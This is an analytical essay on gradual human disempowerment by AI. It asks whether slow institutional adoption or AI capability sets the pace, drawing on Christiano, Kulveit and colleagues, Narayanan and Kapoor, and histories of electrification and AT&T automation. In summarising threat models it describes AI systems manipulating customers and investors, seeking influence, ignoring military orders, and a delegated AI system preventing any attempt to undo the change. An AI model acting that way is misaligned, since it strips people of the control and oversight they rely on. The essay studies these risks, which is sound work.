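# Does slow adoption, rather than AI capability, hold back gradual human disempowerment?

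## Slow failure, and what it means for adoption to be the constraint

Slow failure is an AI risk scenario in which humans lose control of their future through many small steps rather than a single takeover. Firms, governments and media organizations hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems do the job better or more cheaply. Each step may be sensible on its own. By the end, people may still vote, own shares and hold office, but what they want has little effect on what happens. Unlike the more familiar AI catastrophe scenario, slow failure does not require a powerful system that seizes control abruptly, perhaps after deceiving its makers.

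A slow failure requires people to use AI a great deal. A model that could run a tax office doesn't reduce anyone's influence if the office doesn't use it. The pace of the failure could therefore depend on how fast AI systems improve, or on how fast organizations adopt them and laws and habits adjust. If institutions adopt AI slowly, then by the time people begin to lose influence, AI may be far more capable than it needed to be to cause that loss.

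### From Christiano to Kulveit

Discussions of slow failure usually start with *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought the stereotype of a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise was probably wrong, and offered a two-part story instead. Slow failure is the first part, which he called "going out with a whimper."

Slow failure begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that people can measure over short periods and badly for other goals. A campaigner can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob has no such test for whether a vote for Alice would help bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve the measured number. Corporations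 then pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, and police forces pursue a reported sense of security as a proxy for actual security.

For a while people notice where the stand-ins go wrong and patch them. As the system grows more complicated, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error, aimed at another measurable goal. Companies end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact on the world. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expected that there might never be a point when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

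(The second part of the post concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and it mostly ends in a sudden breakdown. One variant is quiet, though: military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.)

The relative speed of AI progress and adoption was part of Christiano's scenario from the start. The scenario assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI," a condition that later summaries tend to drop, and he thought this less likely the faster AI progressed. With fast enough progress, much the same trouble would arise inside a single AI lab before the rest of society had adopted the technology.

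The failure Christiano describes is slow in that it has many steps, but he did not mean that it must take decades. In replies to comments on his post, he wrote that the period he had described "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, with perhaps something like a year between things going off the rails and an overt takeover by machines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, similarly writes that "gradual" means gradual compared with the standard scenario, and that the process may take only a few years.

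The best-known account is now that of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They apply the idea to the economy, culture and the state, and rest their case on six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and economies shape the collective future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labor and thought.
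3. If the systems come to depend less on human labor and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest. A company can turn economic power into favorable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
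6. If several systems drift at once, humans would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues count that last outcome as an existential catastrophe. None of the six claims requires disobedient AI. Mowshowitz stresses that the result follows even if the systems do exactly what their users ask and never collude or revolt. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans will own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replied by proposing a seventh premise, that owners will increasingly let their systems act on their own because owners who insist on supervising will lose to those who don't. Both this premise and the "if" that opens the third claim are predictions about adoption. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why firms and states would want to hand things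 over, chiefly competition, but those reasons don't establish when the handover will happen.

The argument has since spread beyond the alignment forums. A version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and in October 2026 CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Explicit and implicit control

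Explicit control is what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting, striking, and choosing one employer or product over another. Implicit control is more of a by-product of the institution's need for people. If it cannot run without them, it has to keep them alive, fairly healthy and at least grudgingly willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders would prefer.

Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more and is easy to overlook because it has always been present. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they credit much of the growth of responsive government to states' need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security service, and those people can refuse orders. The economy depends on people too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending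 amounts to about 70% of GDP. People receive money because their work is worth paying for, and their spending steers production toward what they want.

The paper's example of what can happen when the dependence weakens is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income. A government that needs little tax from its citizens can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. The analogy is suggestive and, if anything, understates the problem, since an oil state still employs human soldiers and clerks.

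Institutions stop needing people only once a working substitute is in place. Suppose a lab trains a model able to do all the work of a benefits office. The next morning, the office needs its clerks just as much as before, and they can still delay a cruel rule, leak it, or resign. They lose that power once the office has rebuilt its files and procedures around the model and let the old skills lapse. Explicit control weakens at the same stage. People whose labor no longer earns much have less to spend, and voters have less influence over government when elected officials depend on AI to draft the laws and explain them.

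Some effects come before AI is in use. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and individuals stop putting time and money into a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Human capacity then shrinks before any machine has replaced it. Workers may also lose bargaining power merely because an alternative exists, although the size of this effect must depend on how quickly the employer could switch. A replacement that takes three years to install is little help to an employer facing a strike this month. Both effects are exceptions to the rule that people lose implicit control only once AI is in use, but both depend on people expecting AI to be used, and would fade if it never was.

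### The chain from capability to lost influence

Several steps separate a capable model from a loss of human influence, and the benefits office illustrates each one. Capability is what the AI system can do when it is given the task, access and permission, which here means deciding claims correctly. Deployment happens when a company turns that capability into a product an office could buy, regardless of how many do. Adoption is an office's decision to use the product, even if only some clerks consult it about difficult files. Integration comes when the office reorganizes its work, authority and records around the system, so that the office could not function if the system were switched off. Loss of influence comes only after integration, when claimants, clerks and ministers find that they can no longer change how the office decides.

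The links resemble the stages that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use to argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their view, lists the stages as invention, innovation (making products), adoption and diffusion, where diffusion includes changes to organizational structures, laws and norms. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs the stages with different measures: benchmarks for capabilities, studies of how much a tool improves people's work for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later adaptation. People can easily measure one link and draw conclusions about another. For example, a survey in which most employees report using a chatbot is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show whether their employer relies on the chatbot for anything.

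The chain can also stop partway. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland: a technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like other writers of gradual scenarios, include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that those who resist will lose out to those who do not. But that depends on how strong competition is, so it could be false in a given sector or country, or true only after a long delay.

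Integration can also cost people influence while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the AI's output shapes what those teams produce, and the teams win on efficiency, important work may drift from human values without any loss of jobs, so counting jobs would not reveal the change. A loss of influence need not be permanent, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Christiano, speaking to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, said the point of no return comes when people have delegated work to AI on a vast scale. With 100 billion AI workers in place, he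 said, humans have no alternative to them, and the system they make up could prevent any attempt to undo the change.

### What makes a constraint binding

When several links are slow, the one that sets the pace is what economists call the binding constraint. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this idea to explain why reforms that worked very well in some poor countries did little in others. It argues that a reform helps when it eases the constraint that is holding growth back at the time, which may not be the biggest obstacle. For example, removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing if firms saw little worth investing in. In the paper's model, each obstacle has a multiplier, λ, which measures the direct gain from easing that obstacle slightly and is zero when the constraint does not bind.

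Applied to AI, the idea looks like this. Suppose a model could competently handle 60% of an agency's decisions. The law permits the agency to delegate 40%, and the agency has organized itself to hand over 10%. If the 10% all lies within what the law permits and the model can do, then

share handed over = min(60%, 40%, 10%) = 10%.

A better model that could handle 90% would not raise the share, and neither would a more permissive law. If the agency reorganizes so that it is ready to hand over 50%, the share rises to 40%, where the law becomes the constraint. Further reorganizing would not raise it again until the law changes.

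Real limits are less strict than the formula suggests. An agency can often use a mediocre model if it pays for enough checking. The 10% may also include decisions that the model gets wrong, in which case a better model would help immediately. The most serious complication is that the three numbers may not be independent. Hausmann and colleagues found the same problem in economies, where removing one distortion can make others more or less harmful, and they doubted that anyone could work out most of these interactions in advance. With AI, a better model may be easier to organize work around, and that interaction is too large to leave out.

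### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that capability limits the pace. Institutions would then adopt AI about as soon as it can do the work, and where they haven't adopted it, it can't yet do the work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). He observes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and argues that an AI with human abilities should fit in faster, since it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. If capability is the limit, AI should fail at the jobs employers still give to people, even in a fair trial with full access. Reliance on AI should jump soon after new models are released, and should rise very little when laws are loosened or offices are reorganized. If AI stopped improving, the handover would soon stop too.

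If adoption limits the pace, there should be a wide gap between what models can do and what institutions rely on them for, and it should grow when models improve quickly. Two agencies with access to the same model but different laws or records should differ a lot in how much they delegate to it. The release of a better model should barely change measured reliance on AI. If AI progress halted, the handover would continue for years as institutions caught up with existing systems.

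The third hypothesis is that capability and adoption are coupled, because better AI is easier to adopt. Leopold Aschenbrenner held an early form of this view in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he expected that models below a certain level would be a hassle to fit into a company, while "drop-in remote workers," autonomous agents that can use a computer as a human employee does, would be much easier to employ. He thought the change could come as a sudden jump. In the agency's case, raising the 60% to 90% might also raise the 10% to 35%. The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and institutions relying on it for that work. If the hypothesis is right, this lag should shrink with each generation of models, and slow uptake in the early years would be a poor guide to the later ones. Coupling can also run the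 other way. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades, so slow adoption holds capability back.

The capability hypothesis and the coupled hypothesis are easy to confuse because both predict that better models will speed up disempowerment. They differ on what would happen if an institution had the money, legal permission and time to rebuild itself around existing AI. The coupled hypothesis predicts that a good deal would change, while the capability hypothesis predicts little change.

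They also differ on how strong AI would be when a slow failure begins. The threshold capability is that of the least capable AI that could cause such a failure if institutions relied on it fully. The prevailing capability is that of the best AI in existence when the failure begins. The two should be close if capability sets the pace, but if adoption does, prevailing capability could be far above the threshold, and each further year of delay would widen the gap for as long as AI kept improving. Coupling of the kind Aschenbrenner describes limits the gap, because at some level of capability AI becomes so easy to adopt that the delay shrinks sharply.

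## The normal-technology argument for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the fullest case for the adoption hypothesis. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades, since people and organizations have to change before a new capability can have much effect. The essay is about AI's effects in general rather than slow failure. But if they are right, people would also lose implicit control slowly, since that loss comes mostly after institutions have rebuilt themselves around AI.

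### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan's World Bank slides give an example for each of the four stages a technology goes through from laboratory to society. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who create simple apps with AI are early adopters. The adaptation is "extreme personalization," which presumably means that people expect software made to order. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid progress at one stage doesn't immediately speed up the next.

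Invention covers new methods and the capabilities they bring. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers slow invention by concentrating on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. They suspect something similar may be happening now, since the transformer, the design behind current language models, has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. But they say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up."

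Product development is slow where errors have serious consequences and real conditions are hard to simulate well. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to repeat such loops sector by sector, and sometimes organization by organization, since much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten.

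The obstacle they mention most often at this stage is the "capability-reliability gap." An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it almost useless for unsupervised work. Benchmarks usually give the two agents the same score. In the ICML keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported measurements on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

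This is good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and useful products, but weaker evidence that slow adoption is the constraint. When an office turns down an agent because it fails at random, the obstacle is that the agent can't yet do the job, not that the office is slow to adopt it.

At the third stage, early adoption, people have to learn where a product goes wrong and rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but the capability's effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their example is "thinking" or reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models first appeared in ChatGPT,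 less than 1% of users used them on any given day.

But according to the same guide, use of reasoning models rose dramatically after GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. Users had been held back partly by having to pick the model themselves, and OpenAI removed that obstacle for everyone at once. A vendor can therefore end some delays at this stage quickly by redesigning its product, though it can't redesign a hospital's procedures in the same way.

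Even heavy use of AI may not mean that people rely on it much. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, but points out that this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves of technology. They first dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias but now think it has a real cause. Families who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had usually waited for prices to fall and had already tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. Today new capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

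The slowest stage is adaptation, in which organizations, professions and legislatures change their structures and rules. No user can make these changes alone. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it, and factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. As of July 2026, Narayanan thought this stage had hardly begun for AI.

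The best AI-specific evidence in the original essay comes from a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of these systems relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and that none used modern methods such as transformers. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a medical-software company, looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

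Both examples support the argument less than they first seem to. Epic's tool did reach hospitals, so it is better evidence of why medicine should be cautious than that it is cautious. The list of 50 shows that institutions were slow to adopt the newest methods, but also that they were already using crude statistical scores in decisions with serious consequences for people. This matters for slow failure because an institution can hand its judgment to a mediocre system as well as to an excellent one.

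### Slow effects without slow progress

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly." Many readers mistake this for a forecast that AI progress will stall. Interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which they found strange, since a weak model doesn't support their argument. If an agency has organized itself to hand over only 10% of its decisions, a better model won't by itself raise that share. A strong new model is therefore no evidence against their argument unless it also leads organizations to change faster.

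The same reasoning implies that AI would continue to have new effects even if it stopped improving. This is one of the predictions that distinguish the adoption hypothesis from the capability hypothesis. Narayanan agrees that economically transformative AI already exists, in the sense that current models could transform the economy once the barriers to adoption are removed. He expects that to take a couple of decades, as people connect the models to existing systems, supply them with professional knowledge and revise the rules that forbid their use.

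Narayanan and Kapoor's test case is software engineering, where AI is unusually capable, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations stand in the way. If capability were all that mattered, mass layoffs should appear there first. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI has shortened only the second part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases.

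Releases are a crude measure, and each one may now contain more than it used to. Still, the difference is so large that something other than writing code must be holding output back. It is less clear why people should keep doing the last part. Narayanan and Kapoor say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code without fully testing and understanding it, but that is a limit on capability and may not last. They answer that if it goes away, people can still choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. This proposal is reasonable, but it makes humans' continued role depend on a political choice, and better models could increase what people give up by making that choice.

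### Self-improving AI

The most common reason to expect slow adoption to end suddenly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do that research better. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a new drug has to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. Better AI might find a more promising drug without shortening the trials.

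Narayanan adds that people conflate self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which need not arrive together. He also finds the term "self-improvement" ambiguous. A company might mean only that its model proposed thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked, which software could do long ago. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the entire research community, hundreds of thousands of people worldwide. He thinks AI will improve fastest where a computer can check the result, such as in speed and efficiency.

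However, external limits can change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) themselves ask in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* whether simulation and new regulatory processes could make drug testing faster. If people can shorten the trials, AI may be able to help. Some critics also expect AI to remove much of the delay in adoption.

The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. The footnote doesn't explain why, and the concession fits poorly with the claim that the limits are external, since external limits should remain even if AI improves faster. Narayanan partly explains it in his keynote, where he defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. In other words, the argument that adoption will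 take decades rests on a comparison with past technologies, and that comparison would be weakest if AI achieved self-improvement.

It is hard to judge how close such a break might be. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI help with coding. It called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful. But when Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The two results are compatible, since AI could greatly speed up the coding part of research before it can choose a good research question.

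In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI now leads. He predicted that even automating every task wouldn't cause a discontinuity, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. But he also wrote that "full RSI," a closed loop without people, is where the balance between human and AI agency can break, and he proposed it as a target for regulation. This is a larger concession than the footnote. Such a loop could run inside a single company while most of the economy was still learning how to use chatbots.

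### Two separate arguments

The essay also argues that AI is fairly easy to control, a claim that readers often combine with its argument about slow economic effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the two arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that greater capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without alignment, meaning without first making sure the systems have the right goals.

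Narayanan and Kapoor suggest overseeing AI with methods from engineering and computer security. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs, audit it before use, monitor it afterward, and install automatic cutoffs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every action, because they think this usually either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. Their second objection is close to Mowshowitz's premise about owners who supervise their AI, but they think lighter forms of oversight can survive the competition.

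Slow failure doesn't require disobedient AI, so the safety case gives only limited protection against it. Narayanan made a similar point in his keynote, where he called a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian," whether or not the AI is aligned. He shares this fear with Kulveit and colleagues but, unlike them, thinks policy and politics can prevent such a future. Slow diffusion matters because it leaves time for both.

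The argument from slow diffusion also covers less than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, because it does not extend to misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepted the normal-technology view of the labor market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that their view of misuse had never depended on slow diffusion, since an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. It depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

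Slow adoption delays a harm only if the harm depends on organizations that have to change first. It might not delay misuse by a small group of officials or executives who already have the authority to act and need only a capable model, though most misuse isn't slow failure. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because the defenders include hospitals, utilities and public agencies, which tend to change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience, and they complain that sclerosis in the US federal government hinders this.

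### What would count against the thesis

Because no new model can refute the normal-technology thesis, it may seem unfalsifiable, and the authors partly invite this charge. The original essay describes its goal as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the thesis is "almost tautological" in many readers' minds and calls it "a very weak claim." The authors say 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. The word "normal" is also very broad. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one participant doubted that it suits a world in which human chief executives defer to AI on many decisions.

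The guide replies that the thesis is an account of how AI affects society, not a list of the effects it will have. The account sounds trivial to people who already share it, but it contradicts the view that superintelligence is coming, which sounds just as obvious to its supporters. For example, the blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that if AI comes to do everything a person can do, but better, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for humans.

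Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two predictions that could prove false. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that both predictions need more precise wording. Both mainly test their argument about safety, since AI is easier to control if it can't outwit the people in charge. An AI that forecast far better than trained people would contradict the first prediction, but it would be little evidence of how quickly a benefits office can reorganize.

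Their plan to track capability thresholds is more relevant to adoption. They want to turn HAL, their leaderboard for AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, and they accept that crossing one would make their claims about other barriers much harder to defend. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study the pace of diffusion as well as progress toward self-improvement.

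The charge is fair against the claim that capability has to pass through products, adoption and adaptation before it changes society, which is close to a truism. But the claims that this takes decades and that better models don't shorten it much could both be false. The guide calls normal technology "as much a prescription as a prediction," which would allow hasty adoption to count as a failure to take the guide's advice rather than as evidence against it. Taken as a prediction, though, the claim about decades would look doubtful if many ministries, banks and hospitals came to depend on AI for their central decisions within a few years of AI being able to make them. If the adoption lag kept shrinking with each generation of models, the coupled hypothesis would fit the facts better.

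## How organizations absorb a general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come in the last of their four stages, when organizations change to use a technology well. Economic historians have studied this stage closely for electric power, a standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things to go with it. Paul David made the best-known argument from that history in 1990, when he compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to explain why offices full of computers had not become noticeably more productive. He restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

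### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts all turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). They usually began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

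In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. A few put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, but it became the most common method only around the 1920s. Early buyers of motors had hoped to save coal, but energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a large saving hardly mattered. The main benefit of unit drive came from removing the shafts, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter buildings with skylights. Manufacturers reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

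To get those gains, owners had to redesign the factory, toolmakers had to redesign the machines, and utilities had to supply cheap alternating current. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterward. David found that the 1920s surge in manufacturing productivity was strongly associated with unit drive.

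Reorganization explains only part of the forty years, because limited capability also held back adoption in the early years. By David's account, the main technical parts of a universal electricity supply came together only around 1902. The real price of power fell by just 1.3% a year in the decade before that, compared with 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. An owner who held back in 1895 was partly waiting for a better and cheaper technology.

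The dates also show when electricity raised productivity, but factories came to depend on it earlier. A mill that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little, but it would still stop if the power failed. Similarly, a benefits office could let a model decide claims and change nothing else. The office might save very little money, but its clerks could still lose their power to delay a cruel rule. The productivity record may therefore overstate how long gradual disempowerment would take.

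### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Telephone operators used to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it finished converting to dial only in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, picked this case because AT&T lacked the usual reasons for delay. It was large and well managed, could raise capital, and made its own equipment. It also badly needed the machines, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States and operators were over half its workforce. One observer expected it to soon need most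 of the young women in American cities.

Replacing operators was difficult because almost everything else AT&T did relied on them to handle calls. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Callers also asked for exchanges by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial. It had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or move them to new buildings, and teach the public to place its own calls. It had to find other ways to provide information and emergency services. Its accounts changed as its costs shifted from wages to capital, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

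Feigenbaum and Gross capture the problem in a simple model. A firm carries out several activities, each of which has its own task and also uses one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating both tasks in an activity lowers its cost by α, half from each. The firm saves a further β whenever the two tasks use the same kind of technology, whether manual or automatic. Starting from a cost of 1, each activity then costs

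- 1 − β if both tasks are manual,
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β if it automates both.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the manual system costs 0.85, automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, and automating everything lowers it to 0.65. Whenever β is greater than α/2, a firm loses money by automating only the shared task, even if the machine is free. The firm has to either change the whole system or leave it alone. With n activities, changing the whole system means paying for n + 1 conversions instead of one.

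The census records fit this account. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspapers to find when cities switched to dial, then compared telephone workforces before and after. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew, so the exchanges had changed how they worked as well as cutting staff.

Still, the ninety-year figure overstates how long reorganization takes. Automatic switching couldn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s, so almost thirty years passed before AT&T had a machine good enough for its purposes. After that, dial service reached 32% of the Bell System (AT&T's network) by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The exchanges that converted last were mostly small ones, where a machine saved little. If gradual disempowerment depends on institutions that affect most people, the conversion of the last small exchange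 is the wrong endpoint for measuring how long reorganization takes.

Adoption can be much faster when a task has few ties to others. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and doctors could give vaccines and antibiotics without reorganizing medicine. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a similar distinction in AI between "point solutions," such as fraud detection, which fit into an existing process, and "system solutions," which require a new one. Their one example from government is the US tax agency, which had to change practices throughout the organization when it automated the processing of tax returns.

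An organization could adopt AI for drafting letters to benefit claimants within weeks, yet take years to adopt it for deciding their claims. Those decisions are tied to records, payments, appeals and audits, whereas drafting a letter seems less dependent on other parts of the organization.

### Spending first, measured gains later

Economists call the changes an organization must make to use a new technology "complementary investments". They include new procedures, training, software and management experience, and much of the spending never appears as an asset in a firm's accounts. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) work out how this affects productivity statistics.

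Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns 10 of them to spend a year rebuilding its files around a new system. Productivity statistics include their hours as input but not the rebuilt files as output, so measured productivity falls by about 10%. Later the files help the firm produce more, and because nobody recorded them as an investment, productivity seems to rise faster than it actually does. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

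Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a dollar of computer equipment goes along with more than a dollar of extra market value, they attribute the excess to the cost of adjustment and to unrecorded assets that came with the equipment. After correcting for the assets tied to computer hardware and software, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The effects of AI were small at the time but growing. The method assumes that investors value companies correctly, which would be a risky assumption for AI companies during a boom.

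The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Firms might be getting little from AI, or they might be reorganizing around it, in which case people could be losing implicit control before any gain shows up. A dip also doesn't guarantee a later rise, since firms can spend years on a reorganization that fails. David, who was optimistic about computers, warned that neither markets nor history ensured the gains would come.

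### The logistic curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the last users come in. Economists have often described this with a logistic curve, as Zvi Griliches did for hybrid corn in 1957. If s(t) is the share of possible adopters who have adopted by time t, then

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))).

Here t0 is the date when half have adopted, and r sets the speed. When adoption is rare, the share is multiplied by about e^r each year. At the midpoint it rises at a rate of r/4 a year, which is 5 percentage points if r is 0.2 and 15 if r is 0.6.

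To find how long the middle of the process takes, divide the share that has adopted by the share that has not:

s / (1 − s) = e^(r(t − t0)), so t − t0 = ln(s / (1 − s)) / r.

At 10% adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. The time between them is therefore

(ln 9 − ln(1/9)) / r = 2 ln 9 / r ≈ 4.4 / r.

With r = 0.2, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 22 years, and with r = 0.6 it takes just over 7. The electrification figures for 1899 and 1929 imply an r of about 0.14, which corresponds to 31 years. AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940, a period that includes the Depression, imply an r of about 0.12, which corresponds to 38 years.

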